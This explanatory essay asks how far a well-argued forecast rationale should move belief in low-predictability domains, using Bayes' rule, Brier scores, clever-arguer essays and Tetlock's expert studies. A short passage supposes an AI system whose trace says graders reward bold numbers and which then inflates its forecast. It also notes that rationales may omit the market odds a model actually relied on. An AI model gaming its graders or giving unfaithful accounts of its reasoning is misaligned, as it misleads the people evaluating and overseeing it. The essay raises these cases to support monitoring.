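# How much a good argument is worth where forecasts barely beat chance

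## The question and the terms it needs

A forecast rationale is the written reasons that a person or a computer system gives for a prediction. Intelligence analysts attach rationales to estimates about wars and elections, and investment analysts attach them to share recommendations. Language models, the AI systems that generate text, now write them too, with sources and counterarguments. In some fields, informed forecasters do little better than chance, or little better than a figure anybody can look up, such as a market price. How much a good rationale should count in such a field depends partly on probability theory and partly on evidence.

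Suppose a prediction market, where people trade contracts on future events, lists the question of whether two governments will sign a ceasefire by the end of March. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) explains that a contract on Polymarket, a large market of this type, pays one dollar if the event happens and nothing if it does not. Traders have a reason to buy if they think the event is more likely than the price implies, and to sell if they think it is less likely, so a price of 40 cents can be read as a probability of 40%. An AI system puts the chance of a ceasefire at 70% and attaches a four-page memo with dated sources, a count of how earlier talks between the two sides ended, and a fair account of what could go wrong.

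Before an evaluator opens the memo, she has two numbers, the market's 40 and the system's 70. If she knows how the system did on past questions where its forecast was far above the market's, she can decide how far to move from 40 toward 70. The memo might contain a fact that traders have missed, such as a local report that one side has released prisoners. Once she has checked the report, it hardly matters how well the memo is written. If the memo contains no such fact, its quality may still be evidence. If careful memos accompany right forecasts at a higher rate than wrong ones (the ratio of the two rates is called a likelihood ratio), a careful memo is a reason to move further. She learns nothing from a memo's care if the system writes equally careful memos for all its forecasts, right or wrong.

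### Rationales, traces and argument quality

The memo is a rationale because it is written to give reasons to a reader. A rationale differs from a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, which is the step-by-step text that a language model writes before its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) sort what an observer might see by its distance from the model's computation. The closest are the activations, the numbers inside the network, followed by the raw trace, the processed trace (such as a provider's summary) and the explanation that the user reads. The ceasefire memo belongs to this last category. Each step away from the computation can lose information or add distortion. A summary may drop the hedges and changes of mind, and a final explanation may favor clarity or persuasion over fidelity.

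In this report, argument quality means how coherent, relevant, well sourced and complete a rationale looks to a reader who does not know the outcome. A reader who knows the outcome can hardly avoid judging the rationale by whether the forecast was right.

Scholars of argumentation usually divide quality into three parts. In the definitions that *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) reproduces, an argument is cogent if its premises are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion and sufficient to draw it. It is effective if it persuades its audience, and reasonable if it helps to resolve the issue in a way the audience can accept. For forecasts a slightly different division is more useful:

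- Factual correctness: the statements in the rationale are true.
- Logical validity: the conclusion follows from the statements, whether or not they are true. In a forecast the premises rarely do more than make the conclusion probable, so the practical test is whether they support a number near the one given.
- Coherence: the parts fit together and the reader can follow them.
- Sourcing: the cited documents exist, and they support the claims that cite them.
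- Persuasiveness: readers come to believe the conclusion.

A rationale can have some of these without the others. Li and Ma's group describe a model that reported a security hole in a piece of computer code. According to its report, null characters inside a text string would make the program underestimate the string's length and then copy too much into the space set aside. The account is coherent, and all three language models on a jury accepted it, even though they had the code and a reference answer. But it is wrong, because the copying functions stop at the same null character as the measuring function.

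None of the standard definitions requires the conclusion to come true, and some are explicitly about appearances. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* (2024) defines credibility as reasons that "make the author seem trustworthy and knowledgeable". Quality ratings are also noisy. In *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments* (2020), three experts scored posts on fifteen dimensions. Their agreement ranged from 0.26 for emotional appeal to 0.51 for overall quality, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two careful evaluators could easily grade the ceasefire memo differently.

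### The Brier score and calibration

Forecasts, unlike arguments, have a simple yardstick. The Brier score of a yes-or-no forecast is the squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (p − o)²

A lower score is better. If the governments sign, the AI system scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 and the market scores (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36. If they do not sign, the system scores 0.49 and the market 0.16. A single outcome is weak evidence of which forecaster is better, because even if the market's 40% is exactly right, the system will score better four times in ten.

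The comparison becomes informative over many similar cases. Suppose the system gives 70% and the market gives 40% each time, and let q be the share of these events that happen. The system's average squared error is then 0.49 − 0.4q and the market's is 0.16 + 0.2q, which are equal at q = 0.55. The evaluator therefore needs to know whether more than 55% of these events happen. If they do, the system's number is the better one to use as it stands, though some number in between may be better still.

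The score comes from weather forecasting. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) worked through ten forecasts of rain. Brier summed the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", which gives scores from 0 to 2, twice those of the modern yes-or-no version. On the modern scale the ten forecasts averaged 0.095. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who could not tell the occasions apart could have done no better than to say 30% every time, for a score of 0.21. Much of the rule's appeal is that forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they actually believe.

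Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives 70% to 50 events and 35 of them happen, the forecasts are calibrated; if only 20 happen, the forecaster was overconfident. Good calibration does not require much knowledge. Suppose that 30 of 100 events happen. One forecaster says 30% for all of them, is perfectly calibrated, and scores 0.21. Another says 10% for 50 of them, of which 5 happen, and 50% for the other 50, of which 25 happen. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated but has a better score, 0.17. The improvement of 0.04 comes from separating more likely events from less likely ones, which statisticians call resolution.

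### Near chance, compared with what?

A percentage of right answers is informative only when compared with a baseline that was already available, such as a market price. Suppose a market prices each of 100 events at 85 cents, and 85 of them happen. A forecaster who answers "yes" every time is right 85% of the time but has added no information to the price. If each "yes" is treated as a forecast of 100%, the forecaster's Brier score is 0.15, which is worse than the market's 0.1275.

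A baseline is the forecast available without the rationale. It can be a coin flip, a base rate (how often events of this type happen), the median of a crowd or a market price, and the choice affects whether a forecast looks skilled. Even "chance" can mean different things. Always saying 50% gives a Brier score of exactly 0.25 (lower is better), while picking probabilities at random between 0 and 1 averages about 0.333 (*Foresight Arena*, 2026). Base rates are harder to beat. Always answering "no" would have been right for 73% of the 150 markets that Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026) collected from the exchange Kalshi in *TimeSeek*. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave six language models Polymarket questions with no search and no prices. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 0.234 on the recent questions, which is better than a coin flip but worse than the 0.216 from always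 forecasting the base rate. Four larger Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, a modest improvement on the base rate.

Where no market exists, other people's forecasts can serve as the benchmark. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) compare each forecast in a geopolitical tournament with the median of the eleven forecasts before it. This comparison also accounts for some questions being easier than others.

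Forecasts can be right most of the time and still be no better than the betting odds, as the 2026 football World Cup shows. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026) reports forecasts of all 104 matches by four AI systems that searched the web. The result that the odds made most likely occurred in 68.3% of matches. Two of the systems were right equally often, the other two were right less often, and none beat the odds on the Brier score.

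In this report, a near-chance domain is a class of questions on which informed forecasters do little better than chance or a simple public baseline. The definition covers two situations. Sometimes nothing known in advance predicts the outcome, so the baseline is poor too. In other cases, the baseline already contains most of what is knowable. Football odds, for example, are far better than guessing, and an accurate, well-reasoned memo about a match can still only repeat what the odds already reflect. *Foresight Arena* estimates the possible gain over a heavily traded market at about 0.01 to 0.03 on the Brier score.

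Market prices are sometimes wrong, so a small edge over them is possible. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that Polymarket purchases below 10 cents lost about 19 cents per dollar, though the estimate is imprecise and turns into a gain when they weight each group of related markets equally. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI system with a Brier score of 0.075 on questions where the market price scored 0.096. The Brier skill score, which is 1 minus the forecaster's score divided by the baseline's, is about 0.22 here. An earlier AI system had the price in its prompt but did worse than the price on the same questions, scoring 0.109, for a skill score of about −0.14.

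### Why a forecast is harder to check than a proof

In mathematics, a reader can do without a persuasive text. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with the AI model Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, with no paper that a person could read. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the Lean community certified the proof the next day. The proof was close to useless as an explanation, but that didn't make it less correct. Programs are similar to a lesser degree, because a reader can run one and compare its output with the expected output.

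The ceasefire memo is the opposite. Anyone can read it, but its conclusion can't be checked until the end of March. Even then the check is weak, because a 70% forecast allows for both outcomes. Before Brazil played Norway at the World Cup, one of the systems that Ding and colleagues tested gave Brazil 55%, a draw 25% and Norway 20%. It cited Brazil's deeper squad and warned that Norway's attack made an upset possible. Norway won 2–1. The result doesn't show that the reasoning was bad, since a 20% forecast means Norway would win one such match in five.

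A forecast can also be right for bad reasons. *WorldReasoner* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) scores outcome, evidence and reasoning separately because a model may remember the event from its training data, or may cite invented evidence and be lucky. Memory alone can make a large difference. GPT-5.4, answering without search, was right on 69.2% of all the paper's questions, but on 52.7% of those that opened after its training data ended.

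Even in arithmetic, a correct answer can come with invalid steps. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models on artificial school mathematics problems in which a program can check each line. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of the correct answers came with an invalid trace, and more than half of those traces contained no error of form or arithmetic but used the wrong quantities. The program caught this because it had a list of the quantities each step required, which an evaluator of a geopolitical memo does not have.

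### A trace as evidence about the world and about the model

So far we have considered whether a reasoning trace helps to predict the event. It can also be evidence about what the system that wrote it is doing, and why. Suppose the trace behind the ceasefire forecast contains a remark that the graders seem to reward bold numbers, and the forecast then jumps from 50% to 70%. The remark contains no information about the two governments, but it gives the evaluator good reason to move back toward the market price, and better reason to look into how the developer trained the system.

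*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) reports that when models exploit flaws in their reward or manipulate data, this is often explicit in their traces. An evaluator might therefore decide, on good evidence, that the elegance of an AI system's geopolitical reasoning deserves almost no weight in predicting events, and still want to keep and read every trace because it could reveal such behavior.

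The second use also has requirements, one of which is faithfulness, the degree to which a trace reflects what produced the answer. Li and Ma's group argue that faithfulness needs its own evidence, separate from evidence that a monitor can spot bad behaviour. The World Cup forecasts illustrate the difficulty. Gemini, one of the four systems, mentioned the betting market in only 12% of its written rationales, yet its probabilities had a correlation of at least 0.97 with the market's. The text alone isn't enough to tell whether Gemini saw the odds and left them out of its reasons, or whether squad news and recent form led it to the same numbers.

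## How far a good argument should move a belief

Suppose an evaluator reads the rationales behind 10,000 yes-or-no forecasts about wars, elections and treaties, and rates each one "strong" or "weak" before the outcomes are known. (The numbers here are invented to fit a domain where forecasts barely beat chance.) Of these forecasts, 5,200, or 52%, turn out right. She had rated the rationales strong for 60% of the right forecasts, only slightly more than the 56% for the wrong ones.

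### The update in odds form

Of the forecasts whose rationales were rated strong, 3,120 were right and 2,688 were wrong, so 53.7% were right. If she finds the rationale for a new forecast of the same type strong, she should raise her estimate of the probability that it is right from 52% to 53.7%.

Bayes' rule gives the same result in a form that shows where it comes from. Reading the vertical bar as "given", the rule is:

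P(right | strong) = P(strong | right) × P(right) / P(strong)

The formula for P(wrong | strong) has the same denominator, so it disappears when we divide the first formula by the second:

P(right | strong) / P(wrong | strong) = [P(right) / P(wrong)] × [P(strong | right) / P(strong | wrong)]

The left side is the odds that a strongly rated forecast is right. The first bracket is the odds before she reads the rationale, 0.52/0.48, or about 1.083. The second is the likelihood ratio, 0.60/0.56, or about 1.071. Their product is odds of about 1.161, which correspond to a probability of 1.161/2.161, or about 53.7%.

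Now take a field where a reader can test the answers, such as writing short computer programs. Suppose 52% of the answers are again right, and 90% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones pass the test.

| | Rating a forecast's rationale | Testing a program |
|---|---|---|
| Share of right ones that do well | 60% | 90% |
| Share of wrong ones that do well | 56% | 10% |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.07 | 9 |
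| Chance of being right, beforehand | 52% | 52% |
| Chance after a good result | 53.7% | 90.7% |
| Chance after a bad result | 49.6% | 10.7% |

About 32 independent strong ratings would move the evaluator as far as one passed test. If 32 colleagues rated the same memo, their ratings would not be independent, because they would all be reacting to the same prose.

The rule works the same way when the baseline is a market price. If a strong memo in favor of a ceasefire has a likelihood ratio of 1.07, it moves a price of 40 cents to a probability of about 41.7%. The two rates in that ratio should come from questions that the market priced about the same. Otherwise the forecaster may credit the memo with news that the price already reflects.

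People do this multiplication badly. In *On the Psychology of Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1973) told one group of volunteers that a set of personality sketches described 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told another group that it described 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Whatever a sketch contained, the odds that its subject was an engineer should have been 5.44 times as high in the second group, since (70/30)/(30/70) = 5.44. The average estimates were 50% and 55%. One sketch described a well-liked man of high ability but contained nothing relevant to either profession, and the median estimate was 50% in both groups. When the volunteers had no sketch, they correctly answered 30% and 70%. The uninformative sketch made their estimates worse because it led them to ignore a base rate they knew how to use. An evaluator who knows the market price could make the same mistake after reading a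 well-written memo that contains no relevant information.

### What near-chance accuracy implies

She could skip the 10,000 ratings if experts doing little better than chance meant that even their good arguments carried almost no information.

Arithmetic supports part of this. Suppose the average accuracy is 55%, and suppose that no group of forecasts she can identify, by the quality of the rationale or by anything else, does worse than a coin flip. Let s be the share of forecasts in a group that is 90% accurate. The rest are at least 50% accurate, so:

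0.9s + 0.5(1 − s) ≤ 0.55, which gives s ≤ 0.125

At most one forecast in eight can belong to such a group. If the average is 52%, the limit is one in twenty.

This limit is too weak to justify the shortcut. If the excellent group is as large as the limit allows, it contains about 20% of all the right forecasts and under 3% of the wrong ones. Membership then has a likelihood ratio of about 7.4, not far below that of the program test. So a field whose forecasts are poor on average can still contain a rare type of argument that deserves a lot of trust. The limit also allows modest advantages to be common, since half of all forecasts could be 60% accurate.

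The bound also holds only if no group does worse than chance. If half of the forecasts are 90% accurate and the other half 20% accurate, the average is again 55%, but the excellent group is four times as large as before.

It is easy to find groups of forecasts that do worse than a coin flip. A forecaster who answered "yes" to every one of the Kalshi markets that Lee and colleagues collected would have been right only about 27% of the time. If the most vivid rationales tend to argue that something dramatic is about to happen, the forecasts they support could easily be another such group. In a financial market, this pattern should not last long once traders notice it, because they can profit by betting the other way. Intelligence agencies lack this correction because nobody can bet against their internal memos.

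She therefore can't tell from a low average how informative good arguments are. To find out, she has to measure how accuracy varies with the quality of the rationale.

### Arguments chosen for their conclusion

There is one general theoretical reason to expect likelihood ratios near 1, and it concerns how people produce arguments. In *The Bottom Line* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, imagines an auction of two sealed boxes, one of which contains a diamond. There are imperfect signs of which box it is, such as a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds. A clever arguer offers to argue for whichever owner pays more, and the owner of box B bids higher. The arguer writes "box B contains the diamond" at the bottom of a sheet, fills the space above with true signs that favor B, and leaves out the signs that favor A.

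Yudkowsky argues that once an arguer has written the bottom line, nothing added above it can improve its correlation with where the diamond is. If the boxes' owners don't understand the signs of which box holds the diamond, the bottom line is evidence only of which owner paid more. A curious inquirer instead lists all the signs first and then writes down a probability, say 85% for box B. Different signs would have led to a different number, so the number is evidence about what the box contains.

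An AI forecast can be of either type. Suppose a system gives the ceasefire a 70% chance and then writes a memo to support that number. The memo can't make the forecast more accurate, so a reader should trust the 70% as much as the system's record justifies.

*Against the Bottom Line*, a reply to the essay, objects that real arguers nearly always begin with a conclusion. They reach it by intuition, look for reasons that support it, and then check those reasons. Bias enters mainly at the last step, when people stop checking too early or replace a broken argument with another one for the same conclusion. This description seems right, and it suggests that asking whether the conclusion would have changed if the reasons had failed the check is more useful than asking whether the conclusion or the reasons came first.

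How much a selected argument is worth depends on the rule of selection. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007), Yudkowsky describes a coin that is equally likely to be biased two to one toward heads or two to one toward tails. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. According to Yudkowsky, the chance that the coin favors heads could now be almost anything. Working through a few rules shows why:

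- The speaker picked those three flips before seeing the results. Each head doubles the odds, the likelihood ratio is 8, and the chance is 89%.
- The speaker reports every head. The other seven flips were then tails, and the chance is 6%.
- The speaker wants the listener to believe in heads, and names three heads whenever the ten flips contain that many. This happens 99.7% of the time with a coin that favors heads and 70% of the time with one that favors tails. The likelihood ratio is 1.42 and the chance is 59%.

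If the same biased speaker has a hundred flips to choose from, either coin will almost certainly produce three heads, so the report is almost no evidence of which coin was flipped. A capable writer with a search engine and decades of diplomatic history is in nearly the same position, and can find material for a good memo whether or not the ceasefire is coming.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, reached a similar conclusion from experience. In the essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, reposted in 2019, Alexander recalls reading the pseudohistorian Immanuel Velikovsky and finding the case obviously correct. The rebuttals then seemed obviously correct too, and so did the rebuttals to the rebuttals. The cycle ended when Alexander read other fringe authors, whose theories seemed just as well proven but contradicted one another, so most of them had to be false. Alexander decided to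 accept what professors of archaeology believe and to ignore arguments about ancient history, however good. If false arguments sound as convincing as true ones, the likelihood ratio is 1, and "argument convincingness provides no evidence either way".

Alexander's comparison of fringe authors was a rough measurement. Alexander could not tell which of several incompatible theories was true, but at most one could be, so false theories often came with arguments that seemed excellent. An evaluator can easily run a similar test on an AI memo by asking the same system to argue that there will be no ceasefire. If the second memo is as good as the first, the quality of the first is mostly evidence of how well the system writes.

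### When the reader can check the facts

Yudkowsky warns in both essays against taking this too far and dismissing every unwelcome argument as the work of a clever arguer. If a hired arguer points out that the sun is shining, it is still probably daytime.

Yudkowsky's *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007) contains the strongest case for listening to arguments. A famous geologist and a fourteen-year-old delinquent each make a surprising claim about rocks. If neither gives reasons, it makes sense to believe the geologist. But suppose both present full technical cases that are equally good, and the reader looks up the references and finds that they check out. The geologist then has at best a minor advantage. Yudkowsky draws the relation as a chain:

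truth → quality of the arguments → what experts believe

Expert opinion is informative because it reflects the arguments. Once the reader fully knows the arguments, the opinion adds nothing, so P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument). If this applied to the ceasefire memo, the evaluator could ignore experts' near-chance record on such questions, because that record bears on how far to trust their opinion, and she has the argument itself.

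Yudkowsky adds, however, that the reader must know enough to judge a technical argument, which is otherwise just "impressive noises". He also still gives authority some weight, because a better expert is more likely to know of counterevidence and because judging a step may take decades of experience. Knowing enough to judge the argument is the harder condition to meet in a near-chance domain. Experts have spent years reading arguments like those in the memo and judging their strength, yet their forecasts have been little better than chance. An evaluator has no obvious reason to think that she judges such arguments better, so the experts' record is still relevant to how far she should trust her own impression.

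She can still check particular facts. Suppose the memo reports a release of prisoners, and such releases came before 60% of past ceasefires but also before 20% of failed talks. The likelihood ratio is then 3. If the report is true and traders have missed it, the probability of a ceasefire rises from 40% to 67%. For this step she needs only the report and the two frequencies, and she can look them all up.

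How the writer chose the sign also matters. Suppose the writer checked ten independent signs, each as informative as the prisoner release, and reported one that pointed to a ceasefire. At least one of the ten will point that way 99.99% of the time if a ceasefire is coming, and 89% of the time if it isn't. The likelihood ratio falls from 3 to 1.12, and the probability rises only to about 43%. Unlike Alexander reading about the Bronze Age, she can look up the other nine signs.

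Alexander's policy is therefore right when a memo depends on judgments the reader can't test, on a subject she doesn't know. Yudkowsky's reply is right when she can verify the facts, knows roughly how often such facts precede the event, and has some idea of what the writer left out. Her own knowledge helps most with omissions. As Yudkowsky notes, someone who already knows the best arguments on one side has no reason to suspect hidden evidence when she hears the other, and can take its facts at close to face value. Alexander claims to be helpless only against notoriously deceptive arguments in unfamiliar fields.

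### Predicting accuracy from an impression

Most ratings are finer than "strong" or "weak", and statisticians have a rule for those too. Measure both the rating and the accuracy in standard units, which means in standard deviations above or below the average. If the relation between them is roughly a straight line, then:

expected accuracy = validity × rating

Validity is the correlation between the quality of a memo and the accuracy of its forecast. If validity is 0.1, a memo two standard deviations above average in quality, better than about 98% of memos, has an expected accuracy only 0.2 standard deviations above average, better than about 58% of forecasts. If validity is zero, a reader should expect the same accuracy from every memo.

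The formula gives the same result as the odds calculation, a rise from 52% to 53.7%. Among the 10,000 forecasts, the correlation between a strong rating and being right is about 0.04. A strong rating is 0.85 standard deviations above the average rating, and one standard deviation of accuracy is about 50 percentage points. The expected rise is therefore 0.04 × 0.85 × 50 = 1.7 points.

Statisticians call such predictions regressive, because they fall back toward the average. In a 1973 paper, Kahneman and Tversky explained why they feel wrong. They asked one group how impressive descriptions of students were, and another group what grades the students would get. The second question involves much more uncertainty, so its answers should have been less extreme, but the two sets of answers were about equally spread out. Experienced officers on an Israeli army selection board made the same mistake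 when they predicted candidates' grades in officer training. They knew from research that the correlation between their predictions and the results was only about 0.2 to 0.4, so their predictions should have been 20% to 40% as spread out as the real grades. Over more than 200 cases, the two distributions were almost identical, except that the officers predicted too few failures.

*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) gives the example of a company described very favorably. A very high profit seems the natural prediction, even though a description can be just as favorable when it is unreliable. If such descriptions contain no information about profits, the right prediction is the same for every company.

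Kahneman and Tversky's 1977 technical report *Intuitive Prediction* proposed a correction for intuitive forecasts. An editor thinks a novel will sell 12,000 copies, when the average for its type is 4,000. The editor expects to pick the better seller from a pair of novels 80% of the time. Doubling that share and subtracting one gives 0.6, a rough substitute for the correlation between predicted and actual sales. The corrected estimate is therefore 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800 copies. If the editor were right about only 52% of pairs, this figure would be 0.04 and the estimate should be 4,320 copies, even if the manuscript seemed brilliant. The same reasoning underlies shrinkage, the practice of moving a forecast part of the way back to its baseline.

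A weak predictor also leaves most of the uncertainty in place. Under standard assumptions, it narrows the range of likely outcomes to √(1 − r²) of its original width, where r is the correlation between forecast and outcome. At a correlation of 0.4, which is better than many selection methods achieve, the range is still 92% as wide as with no information about the case.

Coherence can raise confidence while lowering accuracy. In their 1973 study, Kahneman and Tversky asked people to predict students' grades from pairs of aptitude tests. They explained that all the tests predicted grades equally well, but that the scores in one pair usually agreed and those in the other were unrelated. People were more confident with the pair that agreed, but the unrelated pair predicts better because its second test adds new information. If each test has a correlation of 0.3 with grades, two unrelated tests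 together reach 0.42, while two tests that have a correlation of 0.8 with each other reach only 0.32. Similarly, if four news articles in the ceasefire memo were based on one official briefing, they would agree, but three of them would add almost no information.

### Why a detailed story can be less likely

Detail creates a similar problem. The conjunction rule of probability is that two events can't be more likely to happen together than either is to happen at all (P(A and B) ≤ P(B)), because whenever both happen, B happens.

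In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) surveyed 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. Adding the invasion made the suspension easier to believe by supplying a reason for it.

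Yudkowsky's *Conjunction Fallacy* (2007) rules out the possibility that analysts in the Istanbul study took the short version to mean a suspension without an invasion, because each group saw only one version and had nothing to contrast it with. A better defense of the analysts is that the longer version reminded its readers of a real danger. A new path to an event is a good reason to think the event more likely, and the mistake may have been that the group that saw the short version overlooked Poland. The experiment shows that the two sets of estimates are inconsistent, but not which set was closer to the truth. Tversky and Kahneman themselves accept that scenarios are useful for stimulating the imagination, but object to using them as the main way of estimating probabilities.

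It matters whether a detail in a memo describes the present or predicts the future. A verified report that prisoners have gone home can make a ceasefire more likely. But if a memo predicts that the foreign ministers will meet in February, agree on monitors and then announce a truce, every step has to happen for the prediction to be right, so each added step can only lower its probability. With five steps, each 80% likely once the previous ones have happened, the full story has a probability of 33%. The chance of a ceasefire is higher than that because there are other ways to reach one, but the writer has to add in their probabilities too. A memo that describes a single path in detail may persuade readers without accounting for the others.

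### Why an error can count for more than polish

The evaluator may learn more from finding a bad mistake in a rationale than from finding the rationale good. Suppose that 2% of the right forecasts and 8% of the wrong ones come with a rationale that misreads the question, for instance by treating an announcement of talks as a signed ceasefire. If 5,200 out of 10,000 forecasts are right, 488 come with the mistake, and 104 of these (21%) are right. Of the other 9,512, 5,096 (53.6%) are right. Finding the mistake therefore lowers her estimate that a forecast is right by about 31 points, from 52% to 21%, while finding no such mistake raises it by less than two points.

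The imbalance follows from a rule that Yudkowsky's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007) derives from the basic laws of probability. Before she reads the rationale, the average of the beliefs she might end up with, weighted by how likely each is, must equal her present belief:

P(right) = P(right | error) × P(error) + P(right | no error) × P(no error)

If one result is common and the other is rare, the common one can move her belief only a little, while the rare one can move it a lot. Most professional writing is free of obvious blunders, so the absence of a blunder is weak evidence. A rare result may still be uninformative. If misreadings were equally common among right and wrong forecasts, finding one would give her no reason to change her belief. Her strong and weak ratings were both common, and they moved her belief by similar amounts, up 1.7 points for a strong rating and down 2.4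 for a weak one.

Serious errors may be more informative than polish. An argument with several steps fails if any one of them fails, and a reader can often see a broken step on the page. To be confident that the argument succeeds, she would have to know that every step holds and that the writer left out nothing important, but she can't see omissions. Studies that score real rationales against outcomes can test whether they follow this pattern.

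The rule also means that if a sign raises an estimate, its opposite has to lower it. Yudkowsky cites Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and in 1631 described their accusers' reasoning. The accusers took an evil life as proof of guilt, and a good life too, on the grounds that witches try to seem virtuous. An evaluator makes the same mistake if she raises her estimate for one memo because its confident tone suggests mastery, and for the next because its hesitant tone suggests honesty.

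Where forecasts barely beat chance, most errors in an argument only remove a reason for departing from the baseline. A misread question is an exception, because the writer has answered a different question and the forecast can be worse than a coin flip. If the system's 70% in the ceasefire memo rested on a prisoner release that never happened, the evaluator should return to the market's 40% but has no reason to go lower. That one error cancels a 30-point difference, whereas good prose with a likelihood ratio of 1.07 would have justified a move of less than two points.

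## How often experts' political forecasts come true

Much of the evidence on how close experts come to chance goes back to Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who spent twenty years collecting and scoring experts' predictions about politics and economics. Commentators often cite his resulting book, *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), for the claim that experts predict no better than a dart-throwing chimpanzee. That was roughly true of the average expert he studied, but some groups did better than others, and forecasters in later tournaments did much better.

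### Experts, chance and simple rules

Tetlock recruited 284 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts, journalists and others, and promised them anonymity. In the basic format, as described in *Expert Political judgment*, Collins's summary of Tetlock's book, each question listed three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election, or economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. The expert divided ten points among the three. Published counts of the forecasts differ. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) gives about 29,000, while a review of *Superforecasting*, Tetlock's later book with the journalist Dan Gardner, gives 82,361. The larger number probably counts the three outcomes separately, since a third of it is about 27,450.

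Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* reproduces the book's results on a composite measure of accuracy, where higher is better. (Foxes and hedgehogs are experts with two different styles of thinking, explained below.)

| Forecaster or rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Recent base rates, two versions | −0.045 and −0.025 |
| Hedgehogs | −0.025 |
| Random guessing | −0.01 |
| Average expert | 0.00 |
| Foxes | 0.015 |
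| Projecting each case's own recent trend, two versions | 0.025 and 0.035 |
| Autoregressive models | 0.07 |

The average expert barely beat random guessing and did worse than rules that projected each case's recent past forward. Rules that applied recent base rates, though, did worse than guessing. The outcomes were far from random. The best forecasts came from autoregressive models, which predict a variable from its own past values and those of related variables. These models explained 47% of the variation in outcomes on average, while the best human forecasters struggled to explain more than 20%.

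Part of the experts' trouble was overconfidence. Events to which they gave a 90% chance happened about 70% of the time, Tetlock says in Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*. According to the review of *Superforecasting*, about 15% of the events that experts thought had little or no chance did happen, and about 27% of the "sure things" did not.

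These figures also show that the experts knew something, because events they called certain happened far more often than events they called nearly impossible. Overconfidence can hide such knowledge. A forecaster who says 100% every time and is right 73% of the time has a Brier score of 0.27, worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. Saying 73% each time would have scored 0.197. An evaluator with a record of such forecasts should therefore read this forecaster's "certain" as roughly 73% rather than ignore it.

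### Foxes, hedgehogs and the better story

Tetlock looked for traits that separated the better forecasters from the worse. Education, years of experience, access to classified information and left-wing or right-wing views made no significant difference. The clearest difference was in how people thought. Tetlock called the two groups foxes and hedgehogs, names he borrowed from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who took them from a line of Greek poetry: the fox knows many things, but the hedgehog knows one big thing.

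Gardner and Tetlock describe the two groups in the lead essay of Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011). Hedgehogs applied one analytical tool to many subjects, kept their analysis simple and elegant, and were far more likely to call an event "certain" or "impossible". They gave many reasons on one side when explaining a forecast, and said "moreover" more often than "however". Foxes drew on many tools and sources, talked in probabilities, and often qualified their explanations with "but" or "although". Collins notes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that foxes did better on both calibration and discrimination, the ability to tell likelier outcomes from less likely ones.

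Hedgehogs did worse than random guessing, a possibility the earlier arithmetic had to rule out. They also did worse inside their own fields than outside them, while foxes did better inside theirs. Hedgehogs may do worse in their own fields because knowing more about a subject gives them more material to support their big idea.

This matters for rationales because the hedgehog's style makes a good story. In *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, the book's first chapter, Tetlock (2005) calls the relationship between good judgment and the qualities the media prize in pundits "perversely inverse". In an example from the Knowledge at Wharton interview, one expert confidently predicts a fundamentalist coup in Saudi Arabia and tells a story about how it will happen. Another lists some sources of instability, then some strong forces against change, and concludes that the status quo will probably continue.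 A television producer will pick the first expert, although Tetlock says people generally expect more change in the short term than occurs.

Journalists have made more of the link between fame and inaccuracy than the data support. Colvin's *Ditch the 'Experts'* (2006) ran under the line "More famous = less accurate". But Overcoming Bias describes the correlation between fame and accuracy as only mildly negative, and lists it among background factors that produced no statistically significant results. The Long Now Foundation's summary (2007) of a talk Tetlock gave that year concludes that the charismatic expert with a great story "is probably wrong" and that the one with a cloud of "howevers" is probably right. Tetlock's foxes, the experts with the "howevers", were more accurate, but not by that much, and even the best of them only approached the accuracy of a rule that projects recent trends.

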